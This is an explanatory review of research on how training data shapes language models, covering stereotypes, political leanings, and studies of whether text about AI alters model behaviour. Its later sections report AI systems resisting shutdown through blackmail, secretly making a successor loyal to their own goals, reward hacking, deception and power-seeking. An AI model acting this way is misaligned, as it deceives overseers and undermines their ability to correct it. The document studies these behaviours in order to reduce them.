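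## Do opinions and word associations in the text predict a model's own?

How often words and opinions appear together in a corpus predicts, to some extent, which stereotypes a model prefers and which political positions it supports. These counts are much less useful for predicting whether one corpus will produce a more biased or more left-wing model than another, because large web corpora contain much the same associations. Models differ most clearly when researchers train them on text chosen for its politics.

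### Measuring the association between two words

The usual measure of association is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they occur together. A PMI of 0 means they occur together as often as chance would predict, and each extra point doubles that rate.

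Suppose a corpus of 100 million words contains "nurse" 10,000 times and "gentle" 20,000 times (these counts are invented), and two words count as "together" when they are within 40 words of each other. Each "nurse" then has 80 words around it, and "gentle" makes up 0.02% of the corpus. By chance, we would expect "gentle" to appear near "nurse" about 10,000 × 80 × 0.0002 = 160 times.

| Word | Count in the corpus | Near "nurse" by chance | Actually near "nurse" | PMI |
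|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 20,000 | 160 | 640 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| strict | 40,000 | 320 | 320 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

The difference between the two PMIs, 2 − 0 = 2, measures how much more strongly the corpus links nurses with gentleness than with strictness, adjusting for "strict" being the more common word.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used such differences to test whether stereotypes in a corpus predict those in a model. They took pairs of sentences that express a stereotype and its opposite, such as a statement that Italy is full of "lazy" people and the same statement with "diligent". For each pair, they calculated a difference in PMI, in this case the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" minus that of "Italy" and "diligent". Leaving the size of the 80-word window out of their formula raises both PMIs by the same amount, so it does not affect the difference.

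### Stereotypes appear early in pretraining

The study evaluates more than 780 checkpoints on two tests, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 sentence pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the scores rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills, and changed little after that.

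To link these preferences to the corpus, Yahia and colleagues ranked the sentence pairs by their difference in PMI and by the model's preference. They removed from both rankings whatever word frequency and sentence length could explain, then correlated what was left. There was no correlation before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was significantly positive on both tests, in OLMo 2 and in a Pythia model of the same size. Step 2,000 is very early in OLMo 2's pretraining, which ran for 1.9 million steps. The correlation also held separately for most types of bias, such as gender and nationality, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training.

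Nadkarni and colleagues reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns in the training text, which suggests that word associations in the text cause a model's preferences, though a correlation across sentence pairs alone cannot prove this. It is less certain that a model reflects its own corpus in particular, because most English corpora probably link "nurse" with "she", and Michaelov and colleagues could predict a model's word probabilities about as well from a corpus it had not seen as from its own.

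A bias score of 50% is not a reliable sign of neutrality. Before any training, OLMo 2 scored 21% on CrowS-Pairs' religion pairs and 57% on its gender pairs. The model had learned nothing yet, so these scores must reflect accidental features of the sentences, such as their length. After 20,000 training steps, the scores were 41% and 63%. The religion score was still below 50%, but it had moved 20 points towards the stereotypes, compared with 6 points for the gender score.

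### Random seeds and data recipes

If a model's stereotypes come from its corpus, a different corpus should change them. Judging the size of such changes requires knowing how much scores vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text. Their overall scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

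Scores for single types of bias varied far more. On stereotypes about physical appearance, scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, a gap of 19 points. But CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs of this type, and the scores of ten models guessing at random on them would typically span about 18 points. A developer who compared two corpora on this category alone could easily mistake chance for an effect of the data.

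Yahia and colleagues then compared 25 models of one billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe. Across five of these recipes, filtered web text from DCLM-Baseline replaces a growing share of Dolma 1.7.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% | 56.17% |
| 25% | 61.82% | 57.66% |
| 50% | 61.40% | 58.56% |
| 75% | 63.49% | 58.62% |
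| 100% | 61.92% | 59.15% |

The StereoSet scores show no clear trend. The CrowS-Pairs scores rise at every step, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times with five scores, so the replacement may have had a real effect on that test. But the total rise is 3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

Removing a source made even less difference. Yahia and colleagues examined versions of Dolma 1.7 without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, and without a collection of instruction examples. No removal changed either overall score by more than 0.9 points. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions.

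The largest effect came from keeping only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as ranked by a classifier for educational text. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, too large a drop to attribute to the random seed, although the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points. The CrowS-Pairs drop would have been hard to predict from a description of the data. FineWeb-Edu, another corpus of educational web pages, gave a score of 57.2%, and a different quality filter raised the score by 3.7 points on one web corpus but lowered it by 1.9 points on another.

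On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 1.8 points across all 25 recipes and 1.2 across the ten seeds. On StereoSet, it was 1.1 across the recipes and 0.8 across the seeds. If changing the seed affects scores as much in the larger models as in the Pythia ones, chance accounts for about half of the variance between recipes.

### What post-training does to stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after post-training. They first added random noise to the model's representation of the subject of a sentence, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference for the stereotype. They then restored one internal activation at a time and calculated how much of the preference came back:

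recovered share = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If the original preference is 0.10, the noise reduces it to 0.02, and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.06, then that activation recovers half of the lost preference. The base model and its post-trained version had very similar patterns of recovery, and activations from one version worked about as well in the other. Post-training therefore seems to leave the internal basis of these stereotypes largely in place.

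The strength of the preferences did change a little, but it didn't always fall. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

These tests measure the probability a model assigns to sentences someone else wrote, and an assistant may assign a stereotype high probability without ever expressing it. *How far can bias go?* (2024) examined model-generated text. For the OLMo 7B base model, the proportions of men and women in each occupation correlated strongly with those in its training corpus, Dolma, but the model underrepresented women in every occupation relative to the corpus. In the instruction-tuned versions, the bias depended on the generation settings, so a prediction from corpus statistics would have to specify those settings too.

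### The political leaning of training documents

Opinions are harder to count than word pairs, because the same words can appear in texts on both sides of an issue. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues therefore had two language models label whole documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They sampled the documents from four pretraining and midtraining corpora and two post-training datasets.

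| Training data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.28 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
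| Preference data | Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The post-training data contain less political text than the corpora, but that text is much more one-sided.

On 2,923 news articles with human labels, the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests the true left-to-right ratios could be higher. False alarms are a bigger problem. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as political, but only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages must therefore be much lower than on news, but the validation did not measure it, because the second validation set, drawn from the Dolma corpus, contained no neutral documents for this task. If the rate were just 1%, about a sixth of the political labels in Dolma 3 would be mistakes, and the ratio would be wrong if those mistakes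 favoured one side.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without a classifier, by counting pages from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This supports the direction of the imbalance, but its size is less certain because the list included 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones.

### Stance scores and the models' answers

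Ceron and colleagues measured which policies the documents favour, which a left-to-right ratio does not show. They had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the political documents supported or opposed positions on eight issues, and calculated a stance score for each issue. On 200 documents with human labels, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. The human annotators agreed closely on environmental protection but only moderately on budget cuts. The table shows the stance scores calculated from Ceron and colleagues' counts for two of the corpora.

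| Position | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Budget cuts | −0.47 | −0.41 |

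To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 policy statements from European voting guides. They presented each statement in six wordings with 12 different instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The average answer on an issue ranges from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour), like the stance score.

The eight scores for a model correlated with the eight for its training data at an average of r = 0.88. The correlation was 0.91 to 0.96 for Olmo 3, depending on the training stage, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

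Eight issues are very few for estimating a correlation. The standard way to find a confidence interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which is 1.376 for r = 0.88. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.447 for n = 8, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.50 to 2.25. Converting back gives an interval for r of 0.46 to 0.98, which excludes zero but includes both moderate and nearly perfect correlations.

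More issues would narrow the interval but would not solve the deeper problem that the corpora are so similar to one another. The stance scores of The Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997, and the average across all pairs of the four corpora is 0.96. A model that resembles one corpus must therefore resemble the others. If a model correlates at a with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at b with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus must be within ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]. Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, so its correlation with The Pile, which a different model was trained on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91.

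The result therefore shows that models lean most strongly on the issues where web text leans most strongly. It is only weak evidence on whether a different corpus would produce a different model. Pythia was the only model that slightly favoured restrictive migration, but text in its training corpus, The Pile, opposes it about as weakly as text in RefinedWeb does, so the stance scores do not explain Pythia's stance.

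The correlation could also have other causes. GPT-5.4 mini may have political leanings, and if it tends to classify ambiguous documents as supporting the positions it favours, the corpora's leanings will seem closer to those of language models than they are. Olmo 3's post-training data also lean the same way as its corpora on all eight issues, so the correlation cannot separate their effects on the finished assistant.

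### Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions and also considered whether models instead reflect public opinion. Their questions came from a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, at least 1,500 Americans had said whether they agreed with the Court's decision. Xu and colleagues asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times per case. They also searched five corpora for documents that mentioned each case or its subject, and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5.

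Xu and colleagues examined the Dolma corpus, and only two of the models, both versions of OLMo, had trained on exactly that corpus. Those two models' answers correlated with the documents in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. With 32 cases, the 95% intervals are about 0.36 to 0.80 and 0.28 to 0.77. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the survey respondents.

Xu and colleagues tested whether models' answers correlate more strongly with a corpus than with public opinion. A significant correlation with the corpus and a non-significant one with the public would not prove this, so they compared the two correlations directly. Because both correlations use the same model answers, they are not independent, and the comparison used the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly the corpus and the public correlate with each other. Both OLMo models' answers correlated significantly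 more strongly with Dolma than with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations of 0.53 with a corpus similar to its own and 0.48 with Democrats did not differ significantly.

The similarity of the corpora limits this study too. GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not published, also matched Dolma and two other web corpora significantly better than any group of respondents. Models seem to resemble web text in general more than they resemble the public. C4 and The Pile differed more from the other corpora, so they allow a slightly better test of whether a model matches its own. T0, whose corpus was based on C4, correlated more strongly with C4 than with the other four corpora, but the difference was not significant. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora Xu and colleagues associated with it.

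They found no significant link to the OLMo models' post-training data, but this is weak evidence that post-training had no effect, because one of the two post-training datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the other for only 10.

### Training on partisan text

To avoid the similarity of web corpora, researchers can train models on text that differs sharply in its politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three came from news sites and three from Reddit, and each source supplied one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, whose economic and social scales run from −10 to 10.

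The models generally moved in the expected direction. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

The shifts also affected tasks that do not ask for opinions. After identical fine-tuning to detect hate speech, the model trained on left-leaning news text identified hate speech against Black people with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text. On hate speech against white people, the Reddit model was more accurate, at 86.9% compared with 86.2%. These differences are small, but testing only the models' opinions would not have revealed them.

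*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Simulated users with different politics argued for a position over five turns, and other language models judged whether the tested model accepted their arguments. Left-wing users had more success than right-wing users even when both defended the same position. By the last turn, the models had accepted arguments for a conservative position from 37% of left-wing users but only 11% of radical right users.

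They then trained copies of two Qwen3 models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The table shows how much more often each copy accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users, in percentage points.

| Model | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 | 14.4 |
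| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 | 8.5 |

This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of opinions in the text. Both versions cover the same subjects in the same kind of source, so mixture shares could not distinguish them. However, the articles probably differ in style as well as politics. The models also saw them at the end of training, when text may have more influence than it would within a corpus of trillions of tokens. The 95% interval for the smaller model, 11.9 to 16.9 points, accounts for variation between the debate questions but not between training runs.

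Post-training can also hide a political leaning without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activations in partisan directions, which shifted a partisan score for the internal state by the same amount in the base model and its post-trained version. On political prompts, the base model's text became partisan, while the post-trained model's stayed balanced. Further training might therefore bring partisan associations back into a neutral-sounding assistant's answers.

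### Why associations predict more than shares

Word associations measure something close to what a model learns in training. PMI can be written as log₂ [P(v | u) / P(v)], where P(v | u) is the frequency of v near u. Training moves a model's predictions towards conditional frequencies of this kind, as in the example of the nurses in novels and newsletters. By contrast, the fraction of the corpus that comes from Reddit gives no information about any particular pair of words.

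Changing a source's share of the corpus can change an association only if the sources differ in that association. Suppose "gentle" appears near "nurse" 2.0 times as often as "strict" in one web corpus and 2.2 times as often in another. Any mixture of the two has a ratio between 2.0 and 2.2, so even replacing one corpus entirely with the other barely changes what the model learns about nurses. For many stereotypes, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline are probably this similar, which would explain why replacing one with the other had so little effect. Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ much more in their politics, and smaller sources such as state media may too.

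Overall scores also hide changes that cancel out. A new recipe may strengthen some stereotypes and weaken others while the average over 2,000 sentence pairs stays about the same. A developer worried about one stereotype should count that association directly, although PMI also has limitations. It treats "Italians are not lazy" as a link between Italians and laziness, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

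The evidence for associations also differs in kind from the evidence for shares. Yahia and colleagues tested associations on thousands of sentence pairs within a single model, but had only 25 recipes to compare, and Liu and colleagues' regression across models had only 92 models. Researchers could test whether associations also explain differences between models by calculating PMI differences separately for each of the 25 recipes. If associations do explain these differences, the sentence pairs whose PMI differences change most between recipes should also be the pairs on which the models' preferences change most.

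## Does text about AI change how models behave?

When developers add documents about well-behaved AI systems to a corpus, the base model makes much better choices in similar situations, and part of the improvement remains after post-training. The amount of text about badly behaved AI is a poorer predictor of how a model will behave. In the main experiment, adding more of this text throughout pretraining produced a finished assistant that behaved better than one trained without the addition.

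### How a description could become a disposition

Novels, film summaries and research on AI safety describe many AI systems that lie, seize power or resist shutdown. Developers train a model on this text and later tell it that it is an AI assistant. If the model predicts an AI's next action from what people have written about AI, it may act out the behaviour that the writers warned against. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

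Text about AI can change how a model behaves only if the model turns statements about a character into behaviour. Suppose that many articles describe a chatbot named Orla that always answers in rhyme. A model trained on them may rhyme when told that it is Orla, even if the corpus contains none of Orla's answers. The words "AI assistant" in a prompt could similarly lead a model to behave the way AI assistants are described in its corpus.

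If text about AI changes how models behave, the balance within that text should matter more than its share of the corpus. Suppose 100 passages describe an AI that faces shutdown, and it resists in 80 of them. Adding 900 passages in which it resists would raise the rate of resistance from 80% to 98%, while adding 900 in which it accepts shutdown would lower the rate to 8%. Where existing text is mostly negative, adding positive examples should therefore have a larger effect than adding more negative ones.

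*Social Priors* (2026) extends the idea to descriptions of the people who use AI, which can change how far a model trusts others.

### Four models with different text about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. The first model received unfiltered text.

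For the second model, a filter removed most text about AI. It flagged any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". The flagged documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced them by repeating other documents.

The last two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots about an AI in a high-stakes situation. Other language models wrote these documents, which made up about 1% of tokens. The AI takes a misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

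The test consists of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and each of these had about 2,800 matching synthetic documents of either kind. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and these had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

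| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI cut the rate of misaligned choices by more than 30 percentage points on both sets of questions. The documents about misaligned AI raised it by six points on the questions they matched and made no difference on the others.

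The filtered model's lower rates suggest that ordinary web text about AI does some harm, but they don't show that the negative text is responsible, because the filter removed neutral and positive text too. Many of the terms that most often triggered it were technical, such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The 9.3% is the share of documents that matched a deliberately broad filter, and nobody knows what fraction of them portray AI as dangerous.

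### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. They also trained versions that received synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows the misaligned choices on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training |
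|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| None, and text about AI filtered out | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Misaligned AI, at the very end | 67.9% | 39.0% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Aligned AI, at the very end | 0.6% | 12.6% |

Post-training narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Of the models in the table, the one trained with aligned documents throughout ended with the lowest rate, although its rate rose from 5.9% to 9.6%. The researchers attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned harmful requests from users, and the test, which concerns deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

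The model with misaligned documents throughout ended ten points below the model with none, and scored 27% against 35% on the article questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, just as 4chan text helped later detoxification. But when the same kind of document came late, the harm lasted through post-training and extended to questions the documents did not match.

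### What the shares predict

The model that received misaligned documents throughout was trained on 5.5 billion tokens of them, or 1% of its training text. The model that received them only in midtraining was trained on 0.5 billion, or about 0.1%. The first model behaved much better both before and after post-training, despite its larger share of negative AI text. That share by itself therefore predicts almost nothing about the finished assistant. A prediction would also require at least the timing of the negative text and the amount of positive text beside it.

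Timing probably also explains a contradiction between two versions of the study. In the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, from December 2025, the model trained on misaligned documents was still worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, at 60% against 46%. Those documents were added only in midtraining, so the result matches the later version's results for text added late in training.

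The share of positive examples is a better predictor. Aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate without any filtering, whenever they were added during training, and the rate was lower both before and after post-training. When the documents were included throughout training, also removing other AI text raised the final rate on the textbook questions from 9.6% to 12.8%, so filtering didn't help there.

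However, the positive text has to resemble the situations in question. The researchers also tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. This reduced misaligned choices far less than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents used in midtraining. A developer who reported only that 1% of a corpus portrays AI favourably would leave out how closely that text resembles those situations, which matters most.

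### Two options and made-up documents

A choice between two labelled options is a crude measure of a disposition because the misaligned option is usually easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. A model can therefore do well by recognising the answer developers want, and may still behave differently when it has tools and a long task.

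Guessing also distorts the scores. Each question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which could explain part of its 45% score and part of the gap between it and the filtered model. Guessing cannot explain rates of 6% or 68%, so the evidence for the effects of aligned documents and of late misaligned documents is stronger.

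The synthetic documents resemble the test much more closely than ordinary text would. A commenter on the first version of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that this similarity caused much of the effect. The textbook questions partly address this concern, but they cover the same themes, and the same model wrote them. On standard personality questionnaires, the four models barely differed in traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The model trained on aligned documents scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences.

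The researchers also trained only one model on each mixture, because a full run costs about $35,000. The error margins reflect changes in wording and don't measure how much a second run would differ. Two odd results suggest that runs do differ. Aligned documents worked much better at the very end than in midtraining, although the amount was the same. The model given misaligned documents throughout also improved sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of those documents had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why.

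Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned option on 43% of the textbook questions, and Olmo 3 7B on 11%. Olmo 3 had no such synthetic documents, but its post-training used much of the same data and added reinforcement learning, and its pretraining corpus was more than ten times as large. A developer can evidently get a low score on this test without such documents.

### Replications at OpenAI and Anthropic

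OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a partial replication on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy of the model was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, a second on 340 million tokens of their misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

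On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. Each did better than the other on one of the remaining two. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks it can complete only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

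On the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well after training on either kind of document as the untouched copy did. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. This would also fit the surprisingly good result for misaligned documents throughout pretraining. The replication used the original documents, so it did not test whether the effects of better ones would have generalised further.

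Anthropic's results are more favourable. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The paper argues that when the model was given tools and a dramatic plot, it reverted to behaving as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. As evidence, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

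They then trained models on synthetic documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or similar tests, so the effect generalised further than the effect of the fiction in *Alignment Pretraining*. Larger models may generalise better from stories, as Tice and colleagues suspected.

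Anthropic has also made a stronger claim in public. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company as believing that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". That may be true, but the success of the good stories does not prove it, because they could reduce the behavior even if the negative text did not cause it. To test the claim, researchers would have to remove the negative text and retrain. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* seems to be the closest anyone has come to this test.

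Training on conversations, like training on documents, can change how a model behaves. On a related set of tests, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to about 1% by training on only 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Statistics about the pretraining corpus would not reflect this change.

### Objections to the method

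Filtering out text about AI could have side effects. In the discussion of the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter pointed out that models also learn from this text which actions people consider bad. A model trained without text about reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded to score well) might hack less often at first. But if training accidentally rewarded a hack, the model would have less context for correcting itself. Tice and colleagues do not recommend filtering out all text about AI.

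Adding documents has critics too. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model could recognise the synthetic documents as fabrications, because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. It might then adopt a character familiar from fiction, someone whose makers have deceived them, and come to distrust its developers. The essay presents this as speculation, and no experiment supports it. One reply proposed telling the model that the documents are synthetic and why they were included, and the essay's author welcomed the idea.

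### Values from the start of pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests more carefully whether early text has lasting effects. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues selected about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, split evenly between harmful and harmless text. They inserted into each selected document a short first-person comment in which an assistant judges the preceding text by a written set of principles. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text.

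One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only at the end. Both trained on exactly the same tokens, so the comparison isolates timing. The comparison in *Alignment Pretraining* does not, because the model that trained on documents throughout had about ten times as many of them. A control model trained on no comments. All three models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, on conversations in which the assistant follows the same principles.

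The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The model with early comments chose risky options, such as hiding the fabrication, 18 percentage points less often than the control model. Late comments brought no improvement. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage over the control was only about 2 points, so small experiments might have missed the effect.

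For jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests), however, late comments worked at least as well as early ones. This may help reconcile the two studies. Late text may be enough for behaviour that later training also reinforces directly, while early text may be necessary for values that must carry over to new situations. This explanation is a guess, because each condition was run only once.

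The benefit of the early comments also depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues post-trained on ordinary answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the assistant's own style, most of the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the connection persona binding, because post-training has to attach the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited certain principles. The model with early comments still cited those principles 21% as often as it otherwise would, while the control model never cited them.

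The models in these experiments learned a character written for the study. The results show that half a percent of the text can have a large effect, but not that the ordinary mix of characters in web text has an equally large one. The researchers measured values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely.

### Character traits inside the model

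*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looks for lasting effects inside a model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find the one for "evil", Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues had the model continue descriptions of a malicious character and of a harmless one. They averaged the activations for each and subtracted:

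v = (average for malicious text) − (average for harmless text)

They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activations while it wrote:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly the resulting text expressed the trait.

In Olmo 3 7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They kept changing afterwards, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant towards evil, sycophancy and rudeness, but humour took much longer to develop.

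Preference tuning did the most to weaken steering towards evil and sycophancy, while supervised fine-tuning weakened only steering towards rudeness. The results were similar in Apertus, except that vectors for evil taken before it had trained on 13 trillion of its about 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the traits and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. But that strength is most of what matters to a developer. An assistant that researchers can push towards cruelty may still rarely be cruel. Almost any large corpus contains enough villains for a model to learn what evil is, so early persona vectors probably reveal little about how corpora differ. Two of the study's researchers also worked on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

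### What later training can undo

Minder and colleagues make a bolder claim, that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. The results of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, are hard to square with a strong version of that claim. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They fine-tuned base models on 11 mixtures of these answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic, and measured

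agreement = matches with Democrats / (matches with Democrats + matches with Republicans)

A model that matched Democrats on 60 questions and Republicans on 20 would score 0.75. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave Llama 3.1 8B scores from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture with 40 to 60% Democratic answers returned models to a neutral score of 0.5, whatever their earlier score. Preference tuning was less effective. Balanced data changed models' scores little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When the training sequence included reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore neutrality from some starting points.

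All these preferences came from fine-tuning, so the experiment does not measure how long preferences from pretraining last. The training also included paraphrases of the questions it covered. On questions it did not cover, the models' opinions moved in the same direction but by less. This suggests that the studies may differ because post-training can overwrite the behaviour it addresses directly, while pretraining matters more for behaviour that post-training barely covers. For example, the safety examples in *Alignment Pretraining* did not cover power-seeking, and Claude 4's safety chats did not cover the use of tools.

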